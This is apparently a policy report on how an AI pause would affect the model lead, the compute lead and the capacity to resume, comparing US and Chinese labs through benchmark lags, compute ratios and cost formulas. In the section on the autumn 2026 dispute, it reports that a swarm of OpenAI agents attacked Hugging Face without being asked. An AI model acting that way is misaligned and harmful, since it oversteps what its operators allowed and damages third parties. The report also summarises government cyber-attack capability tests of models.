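# Model Lead, Compute Lead and the Capacity to Resume After an AI Pause

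## What a pause stops and what it leaves running

A pause on artificial intelligence halts or tightly limits the development of AI systems more capable than existing ones. A government can impose a pause on its own companies, or several governments can agree on one. The idea has circulated since 2023. Its supporters fear that developers will lose control of very capable systems, or that criminals and hostile states will misuse them. Most people who want a complete stop want a mutual one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. A mutual stop requires every state with a serious AI industry to join, and one may refuse. In this report, a participant is a state that observes the pause, together with its companies, and a holdout is a state that stays outside and keeps developing.

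Suppose that some months into a pause the holdout produces a model as good as the participants' best. Some observers will conclude that the participants have lost their lead. Others will say the lead is intact because the participants still own many times more chips, still employ the people who built the earlier models, and can start again when they choose. The two groups may agree on every fact but mean different things by "lead". Understanding how those meanings differ requires knowing what work an AI developer does and which parts of it a pause would stop.

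### What developers use computing power for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States and Britain, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how a program turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Specialised chips in data centres do the arithmetic. The industry calls this processing power "compute" and measures it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication.

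Training sets a model's weights. The developer runs huge quantities of text, code and images through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the data a little better. The model then attempts tasks such as repairing a program, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights again to favour whatever scored well. A large training run can use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

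Before they commit that much to one run, researchers carry out experiments, mostly far smaller trial runs that test a new design, a different mixture of data or a cheaper training method. Few of the trial models reach customers, but the company keeps the knowledge of what worked and what failed.

Inference means running a finished model. Answering customers uses compute, as does running AI agents. Laboratories now also use some inference for research, by having their models write code and run experiments for the next generation. Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought therefore treats chips partly as labour, arguing in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that more compute lets a laboratory put more AI models to work as researchers and run more experiments in parallel.

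The same chips can do all of this work. A cluster that finishes a training run one week can serve customers the next, and an outsider would struggle to notice the change. A columnist writes in *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* (The New Indian Express) that a data centre training a successor model looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes.

A finished model stays as capable as it was when its training ended, and at the pace of recent years a rival overtakes it within months. The chips that trained it can be used for the next run and remain useful for years. The engineers know which attempts failed, and much of that knowledge is not in the weights or in any published paper. Research ideas also carry over, since a more efficient training method makes every later model cheaper to train. Chips age, people resign and ideas leak to competitors, but these losses usually take longer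 than a rival takes to overtake a model. A pause can therefore stop a country's models from improving while leaving most of the means of making better ones in place.

### Four forms of pause

Proposals differ in which activities they would stop.

| Form of pause | Stops | Leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | The release of new models, for a set time | Training, experiments, internal use of new models, service on released ones |
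| Halt on large training runs | Any training run above a set amount of compute | Smaller runs, experiments, inference, chip purchases |
| Cap on compute | Use of compute above a ceiling | Any activity that fits under the ceiling |
| Ban on capability research | Work on more capable models, at any scale | Safety research, service on existing models, chip purchases |

Delayed release is a borderline case of a pause. The developer holds a new model back from the public for testing but continues training as before. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, declined to count such delays as a way of pacing development because they do not slow the growth of capabilities. It still discussed them because American regulation appears to be moving in that direction.

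A halt on large training runs needs a compute threshold to define which runs are large. The most detailed design among recent proposals is the Compute Pause Button, from Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They report that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling on the total compute of a training run, and 10^20 operations per second as a threshold for the speed of a chip cluster. A cluster rated at that threshold and running at full speed would reach the training ceiling in 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours, and a slower cluster could reach it with more time. Because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the ceiling regularly.

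A cap on compute limits the total a developer may use, regardless of the size of any single run, and lets the developer choose how to use it. Its effect depends heavily on which activities it covers. Parrack has in mind a cap on research and development alone, which would let companies keep deploying AI to customers with as many chips as they like. A cap on the chips a country may own or produce would also limit deployment.

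A ban on capability research restricts laboratory work the most, because it covers the small experiments that a halt on large training runs permits. It is also the hardest to define, since much safety research involves training models. A narrower version would restrict only the use of AI to automate AI research, a measure that ChinaTalk groups with limits on compute.

States could combine these forms of pause. None of them would require a company to dismiss its researchers, and only a cap on chip ownership would require anyone to give up chips.

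### Three things called a lead

The model lead is how much more capable one side's best model is than the other's. One can measure it as a gap in test results, or as the time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best model today. Either measure also depends on which models one counts. A laboratory may keep its strongest model private for months, in which case comparing only released models understates its lead.

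The compute lead is the ratio of one side's usable AI computing power to the other's. Usable computing power includes chips that a company rents abroad, but not chips that sit in a warehouse for lack of electricity. Anthropic, in an essay on American and Chinese prospects for 2028, called compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". Compute is only one ingredient, though, so one can use the ratio to estimate how much each side could train and how many copies of a model it could run, but not how good either side's present model is.

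Resumption capacity is how soon and how fast a paused participant can advance once it restarts. It depends on chips, teams that have stayed together, up-to-date software and data, and research ideas ready for a large run. A count of chips therefore measures only part of it, since a state with an enormous number of chips could still restart slowly if its best engineers had left during the pause. No leaderboard ranks countries by resumption capacity.

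### A participant and a holdout

In this example, P is a participant in the pause and H is a holdout. When the pause begins, H is six months behind in models, meaning P first had a model as good as H's current best six months earlier. H has one sixteenth of P's compute. P plans to halt large training runs for 24 months, while H halts nothing. During the pause, P keeps serving its existing models, buying chips and paying its researchers, who may run small experiments.

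The numbers are illustrative but close to published estimates for China and the United States. ChinaTalk, drawing on the research organisation Epoch AI and the think tank Institute for Progress, puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, with the top American laboratories having roughly sixteen times the compute of their Chinese counterparts. Other counts of compute give smaller ratios; Parrack uses nine to one for the two countries.

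Suppose H catches up with P's model in month 12. This date is an assumption. It can't be worked out from H's six-month lag, because H has far fewer chips than P had when it made the same progress, and P has stopped releasing new models for H to learn from. The model lead is then zero in month 12, and if H continues development, it will have the better model for the rest of the pause. P's compute lead may not have changed. If both sides have added chips at the same percentage rate, P still has sixteen times as much compute as H and could match everything H runs with about 6 percent of its own.

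P's resumption capacity in month 12 can't be inferred from any of these figures. P's companies might have kept their teams together and spent the year on small experiments, so that they could begin a large run within weeks of a decision to resume. Or they might have lost half their staff and stopped maintaining their training software. P's model scores and chip counts would be the same in both cases, but H should fear the first much more than the second.

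### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spend the time on safety. He proposes outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, then whatever coordination with authoritarian governments proves possible. He wants a tight limit, but writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical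 progress".

The American lead over China limits how much the plan can slow American companies. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) summarises the argument that if they slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects could move ahead and create a serious danger to national security. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible" (quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*), and he asks Washington to withhold advanced chips from China, act against chip smuggling and stop unauthorised distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

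The columnist in The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. A country can do both, because slower development reduces its model lead while chip controls act first on its compute lead, and one lead can grow as the other shrinks. The column's better point comes from a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which models a race between two players. In one of its outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints, much as H does. The laggard stops sprinting because it comes to fear catastrophe more, not because it lacks chips. If that is right, chip controls will not bring H into the pause, though they may still affect what P keeps while H stays out.

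President Donald Trump refused within hours. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei, as had Elon Musk. Two days later, Trump called the alarm "a hoax" in a telephone call with Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily, however, described the call for a slowdown as an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

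The two governments kept talking. In late September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026); "super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The next day his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks contained this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and it would not limit training or research in any case. Trump also spoke of "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd,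 *Bessent*, The Epoch Times, 2026), but he repeated that whoever wins SI wins.

Amodei published a second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed on 2 December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. According to the review, the essay's principles for legislation include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Trump did not say how "leading" should be measured. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, published the day after Amodei's first essay, had already asked what it means to lead in AI: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. At the end of October, Parrack argued that the United States has room to slow down because its lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research. ChinaTalk reached a similar conclusion in December. It expects limits on compute or on automated research to shrink the US lead by a good part but not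 eliminate it, and it rejects what it calls the common intuition that China would continue at about the same rate until it took the lead. But ChinaTalk measures the lead in months between models, while Parrack measures it mainly as a ratio of computing power, so the two could agree that the United States has room to slow down and still disagree about what lead it would have left afterwards.

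## The lead in models

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones. Estimates published in 2026 range from one month to nine months. Much of the spread comes from differences in the tests analysts choose, the models they compare and the dates they assign to those models.

### Ways of scoring a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. Because some benchmarks are far harder than others, a score of 60 percent on one may be more impressive than 95 percent on another. Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using item response theory, a statistical method from school testing. The method estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are at the same time. A model of capability C should score, on a benchmark of difficulty D,

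score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. Epoch fits all these values to all known results at once, so one can compare two models that took different tests. To fix the scale, it gives Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, 150.

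The formula also shows why the gap between two models' percentage scores depends on the difficulty of the test. Once a model's capability is far above D, it gets nearly everything right, so a much better model can score only slightly higher. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Mythos Preview 99.5 percent on a set of school math competition problems. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser, they scored 21 and 57 percent. An average that includes many easy tests makes the two models look closer than they are on hard ones.

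Preference rankings work without a marking scheme. The website Arena shows users two answers from unnamed models, asks which is better, and turns millions of these votes into ratings like those of chess players. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena at about 2.7 percent in 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) summarised the Index as evidence that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage. The percentage means little, however, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing the predicted win rates. The best models have ratings of around 1,500, so 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and under the usual rating formula the stronger model would win about 56 percent of its contests.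 Users therefore slightly prefer the American model for the tasks they give it, but few of those tasks test skills such as breaking into a corporate network.

Tests in a single field can cover exactly that kind of task. They are the most useful tests for anyone worried about one particular danger, but they may be a poor guide to anything else.

### Seven months on average

Epoch AI used its index to compare American and Chinese models from 2023 to the end of 2025. Every model at the frontier in those years was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch measures the lag as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag reached 14 months because no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI released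 in March 2023, until May 2024.

A lag measured in calendar time grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, then drops suddenly. Two analysts who use the same method a few weeks apart can therefore publish quite different numbers. For example, Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, which scores 145.3, on 24 September 2025. The first US model at least that good was OpenAI's o3, which scores 146.8 and was released on 16 April, so Qwen3-Max was just over five months behind at release. If no better Chinese model had followed, the lag would have reached eight and a half months by the end of December.

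Newer estimates are close to the old average or somewhat below it. Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months. This gap roughly tracks the Chinese lag, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. Late in 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the Chinese lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

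### One model, several lags

The table compares lags, in months, for three Chinese models. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a popular ranking that combines benchmarks using weights its makers choose. The lags on it come from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, on the personal website yaroslavvb, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026). The cyber figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

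| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Broad capability scale | Cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yaroslavvb: 2.2 | CAISI: about 8 | AISI: 5 on short tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb: 3.4 | CAISI: about 6 | AISI: 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01: 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01: 4.4 to 5.3 | No estimate in months |

The Artificial Analysis index gives the shortest lag for all three models. scaling01 points out that 58 percent of its weight goes to agent tasks and fairly short programming problems, and that it does not adjust for the difficulty of each test. He regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Chinese developers do well on that measure, and customers may care about little else. The broad scales are better evidence for a state trying to judge how close a rival is to the most dangerous capabilities, though scaling01 calculated his figure for Kimi K3 from preliminary results.

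Developers may also train their models towards public tests. CAISI has an unpublished programming benchmark, PortBench, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 61 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, the same models scored 75, 87 and 81, in that order. Z.ai may have trained its model towards the public test, or PortBench may be hard enough to separate the models. Either explanation fits the scores, and in both cases the public test understates the gap.

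AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of cyber test. On 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer of these networks. In 2025 AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed. AISI also warned that its result could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump in cyber capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026.

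Moonshot released Kimi K3 three months after that jump. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the programming of what a website's visitors see. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The list contained no cyber tests, but the British and American institutes ran some and published the results a week after the release in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

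In one test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, the best American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. The institutes ran only a few tests, and the simulated network had no defenders, so the results are better evidence of the gap between the models than of what K3 could do to a well-protected company.

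The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation is one reason for K3's weakness in cyber. This is plausible because the public versions of the American models have safeguards against misuse, which probably leave fewer answers about cyberattacks to copy. K3 also shows that a model can be far less capable than its rivals even when it is only months behind. American models had made their leap just three months earlier, but K3 still lacked many of the resulting capabilities.

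In the autumn, one press report put the US lead over China at a record low, and another a few weeks later said it was widening. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence finding of 5 October that the best Chinese model trailed by 3 percent on the LiveBench ranking, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, but only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a gap of up to nine months. It gave scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 65 for Anthropic's newest model and 47 for the best Chinese one, after a recent change to the index that put Chinese models somewhat further behind.

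The article gives nine months as an estimate of what the lag would be if American companies' defences against distillation slowed Chinese development further, not as a measurement. For the existing lag, it cites two shorter figures: three to six months for open-weight models, estimated by the software organisation Mozilla in September, and six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which it attributes to Epoch AI. Excluding the Artificial Analysis index, estimates of the existing lag seem to have stayed between about three and eight months through 2026, while headlines went from reporting parity to reporting a growing American lead.

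### Points and months

When both sides advance steadily at the same speed, the capability gap in points equals that speed multiplied by the calendar lag. If the frontier gains about 15 ECI points a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of 15 × 7/12, or about 9 points. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from September 2024 onwards, the gap is about 8 points.

Converting between months and points works only roughly, as Epoch's averages show. At 14 points a year, the four-month lag of open-weight models in 2026 should mean a gap of fewer than 5 points, but Epoch measured 8, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier edition of the comparison found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points. The mismatch arises partly because models improve in steps. Suppose the leader and the follower both have models at 150 points, and the leader releases one at 155. The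 next day the gap is 5 points and the lag is one day. If neither releases another model for three months, the gap is still 5 points but the lag has grown to three months.

Analysts can smooth out the steps by fitting a line to each side's releases and measuring the distance between the lines. For Kimi K3, scaling01 gets 6.1 months with this method, and 4.4 to 5.3 months by comparing it with the nearest American models. The fitted line is less sensitive to the date of the last release, but it can hide a real change of pace.

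### After the leader stops

In the example from the previous section, P halts its large training runs and H does not. We assume that P had been gaining 1.25 points a month, or 15 a year, and that its small experiments add nothing to its best model during the halt. H's six-month lag therefore equals 7.5 points at the start. The table shows what happens if H improves at P's old rate and if it improves at half that rate.

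| Months since P stopped | Gap, full speed | Lag, full speed | Gap, half speed | Lag, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 points | 6 months | 7.5 points | 6 months |
| 3 | 3.75 points | 6 months | 5.6 points | 7.5 months |
| 6 | 0 | 6 months | 3.75 points | 9 months |
| 9 | H is ahead | H is ahead | 1.9 points | 10.5 months |
| 12 | H is ahead | H is ahead | 0 | 12 months |

At full speed, H repeats P's history six months later. In month 3 it has the capability P had three months before the halt, so it is still six months behind. In month 6 it reaches P's final model, which is by then six months old. The lag has stayed at six months, as it would have if P had never stopped, but the gap has fallen to zero.

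If H moves at half P's earlier speed, its calendar lag grows even as it catches up with P's model, because it needs two months to repeat each month of P's progress. When H draws level, P's model is twelve months old. An analyst who tracked only the calendar lag would have reported every month that H was falling further behind. A government relying on those reports might conclude that it could safely extend the pause when its model lead was about to disappear.

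Once P has stopped, the calendar lag measures the age of the work that H has matched. P's government needs to know how much work H has left, which depends on the gap in points and H's present speed. Scaling01 calls the calendar lag backward-looking and contrasts it with a forward-looking measure, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present model. The two can differ a lot even without a pause. He put Kimi K3 about five months behind in July 2026, but projected that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its launch. His 90 percent range is wide, from 8.7 to 14.4 months, because the projection assumes that the Chinese trend continues, which recent chip rules and defences against distillation could prevent.

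### Models that laboratories hold back

Most published comparisons date a model by its release, but laboratories have working models before that. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. When Qwen3-Max was released, it was five months behind o3 counting from o3's release, but nine months behind counting from the announcement. The nine-month figure may overstate the lag, since the version released in April may not have been identical to the one announced.

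Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's document about the model. Anthropic launched it for a limited group of organisations on 7 April, and on 9 June released Fable 5, which has almost the same ECI score. Scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model derived from Mythos. If so, Anthropic had this level of capability about 15 weeks before ordinary customers did. Here too, the version staff used in February may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later tested.

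Governments can lengthen the wait between finishing a model and releasing it. In late June, the Trump administration was still debating how best to release Anthropic's newest models, Axios reported. In July, scaling01 guessed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished stronger ones and were holding them back because the release rules were uncertain. Kimi K3 was then third on the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). K3's rank in July had depended partly on what American companies had not yet released, though the later releases do not prove that the new models were already finished in July.

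The internal lag, which also counts unreleased models, is the deployed lag between released models plus the time the leader holds back its models, minus the time the follower holds back its own. If the deployed lag is seven months, the leader holds its models for three months and the follower for one, the internal lag is nine months. If both wait equally long, the two lags are the same. ChinaTalk believes that American laboratories hold their best models for longer than Chinese ones do, and adds two months on its own judgement. Good data are scarce on both sides. "The best metrics are the numbers we don't have," the policy researcher Lennart Heim says in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

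A rule that delays releases changes the deployed lead most. Suppose that P and H both release models as soon as they finish them, until P starts holding each new model for six months while it continues training. For the first six months P releases nothing, and H, at its usual speed, draws level with P's last public model. Leaderboards look the same as they would if P had stopped training, so nobody can use released models to tell whether P is observing a halt or just keeping its progress private. After those six months, P begins to release better models and stays level with H in public while keeping its six-month internal lead, whereas H would move ahead if P had really halted.

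A real halt can also begin when P has fully trained models that it hasn't released yet. If the terms of the halt allow P to release them, P's lead in deployed models may grow in the first months of the pause without any new training. H could easily mistake such a release for a violation.

### Copies and the next model

Two countries with equally good models can get very different amounts of work from them, because the number of copies each can run depends on its chips and on how much compute each copy needs. If P and H had models with the same score that needed the same compute per copy, P, with sixteen times the compute, could run sixteen times as many copies. Scaling01 makes this point about a race or a war, in which a million of the latest chips would support far more copies than a million older ones.

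Cheap models offset some of that advantage. At list prices, an attempt at AISI's simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. More attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed, and DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the other two.

A score also doesn't show when the next model will come out. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to rented computing power abroad, and a person familiar with its operations thought Kimi K4 could slip to mid-2027. Z.ai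 missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because distillation had become harder. It instead released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing, smaller model.

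## The lead in computing power

The rented chips that Moonshot fears losing are hard to assign to one country. An interview in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* recounts the White House's claim that the company trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. These chips count toward China's total if an analyst sorts chips by user, but not by location. The size of a compute lead also depends on whether the analyst compares countries or single projects, and whether they count installed chips or chips added each year.

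### What the ratios count

Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert them into equivalents of one well-known chip, such as Nvidia's H100 from 2023. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim counts about 3 million chip dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made for Huawei as roughly 1 million H100s. Huawei had ordered the dies through a proxy company in breach of American export rules. Such conversions leave out practical differences. Heim writes that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's best chips to match a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, and that the Huawei chips would use more electricity and be harder to coordinate.

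Besides Heim's, estimates come from 80,000 Hours, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and *Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* includes the Institute for Progress's estimate.

| Source | What it compares | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, via ChinaTalk | Compute available to the top laboratories, including what Chinese ones rent abroad | 16 to 1 |
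| RAND, 2025 | National totals for all uses (77 and 12 percent) | 6.4 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project, for 2024 | National stocks of advanced AI chips (75 and 15 percent of the world's) | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, for 2025 | Anthropic's compute spending against that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined | Over 10 to 1 |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Output of new AI computing power | About 50 to 1 |

The table's ratio of 5 compares countries and its ratio of 16 compares laboratories, so they do not show that the American lead tripled between 2024 and 2026. The two are easy to confuse, and 80,000 Hours itself gives 16 to 1 as the ratio between the countries. The shares Heim gives imply a ratio of 6.4, but he writes of "roughly 10 times more compute capacity".

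China adds more computing power than its own chip output provides because it also acquires chips it doesn't make. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others, and rent the most. The legal purchases include more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that fall just below the limits in the export rules. AI Futures Project instead estimates additions from spending. In 2025 Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, and sanctions made each unit of compute about 60 percent more expensive for them. American companies would therefore have added about 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times as much compute. Because this is close to the existing fivefold lead, AI Futures Project expects the ratio to stay about the same through 2027.

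### One project against a country

A national total says little about who can train the best model if dozens of companies share it. AI Futures Project estimates that Google, probably the richest American company in compute, had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. A state that pools its chips can therefore compete with a much richer rival that doesn't. The ratio between the largest projects is

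project ratio = national ratio × (leader's share in its largest project / follower's share in its largest project)

Suppose that P has five times as many chips as H, say 100 units against 20. P's largest project holds 10 percent of P's stock, or 10 units. If H moves half of its stock into one national project, that project also has 10 units. Neither side's total stock has changed, so the national ratio is still 5, but the ratio between their largest projects is 5 × 0.1/0.5 = 1. If H pools three quarters of its stock, its project is 1.5 times the size of P's.

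In *Why America Wins*, China has 15% of the world's compute and starts to pool it in 2026, bringing 10% of the world's compute into one national project. The leading American company has 15% to 20%, so the American project is 1.5 to 2 times as large as the Chinese one, although the United States as a whole has 5 times as much compute as China. The essay treats this as a cautious estimate of the American lead because it assumes that China quickly centralises almost all of its compute and that America barely centralises.

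China's leading developers were still releasing rival models late in 2026. Pooling might also achieve less by then than the 2024 figures suggest. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, each of the American technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. If so, one of these giants could outmatch a fully pooled Chinese effort, provided it took its chips away from customers. Pooling would also create problems for H, because chips of different makes in different cities are hard to use together in one training run, and companies that give up their chips can't serve their own users. P could pool too, and in the example, merging its largest company with another of the same size would restore a twofold lead.

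### Most research compute goes to experiments

A laboratory also divides its compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models. They used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI, and the spending that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

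For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu worked out the cost of each final run from the number of operations it needed:

cost = operations / (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimates assume a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second per chip for most models, a utilisation (the fraction of peak speed reached in practice) of 15 to 35 percent during the main stage of training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million.

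| Company | Period | Research compute | Share in final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The companies spent the rest of their research compute budgets on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute but only 15 times as much on final runs. A follower that can learn from others which methods work should need fewer experiments, and the high share MiniMax spent on final runs fits that idea. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video models. The shares also measure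 spending rather than operations, and chips probably sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

The split affects what a pause stops. A halt on final runs alone would have affected only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Some of the other work would also have exceeded a threshold for large runs. Even so, P could still use much of its compute lead for small experiments while its best model stayed the same.

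### From sixteen times the compute to half a year

If American laboratories have 16 times the compute, a lead of six or seven months looks small. The main reason is that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. Each doubling adds about the same amount of capability, whether from 1 unit to 2 or from 8 to 16, and a sixteenfold lead is only four doublings.

The Institute for Progress converts the 16 to 1 ratio into a lead of about 13 months, based on the historical relation between compute and capability. It estimates that China recovers about 6.5 of those months through distillation. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured.

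Thirteen months for four doublings comes to 3.25 months each. At that rate, a fivefold lead would be worth about 7.5 months and a fiftyfold lead about 18, so even tripling the ratio from 16 adds only about five months. Time can replace chips in this way because software improves. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 3.25 months, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present model after four halvings. The general formula, for a follower whose own stock of chips stays the same, is

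months = 12 × log(compute ratio) / log(yearly fall in the compute needed)

The Institute's 13 months imply that the requirement falls about thirteenfold each year, which is within the wide range of published estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the training compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, where one way of combining the data gives a sixteenfold annual fall and another gives a sixtyfold one.

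| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Lag for a follower with one sixteenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 21 months |
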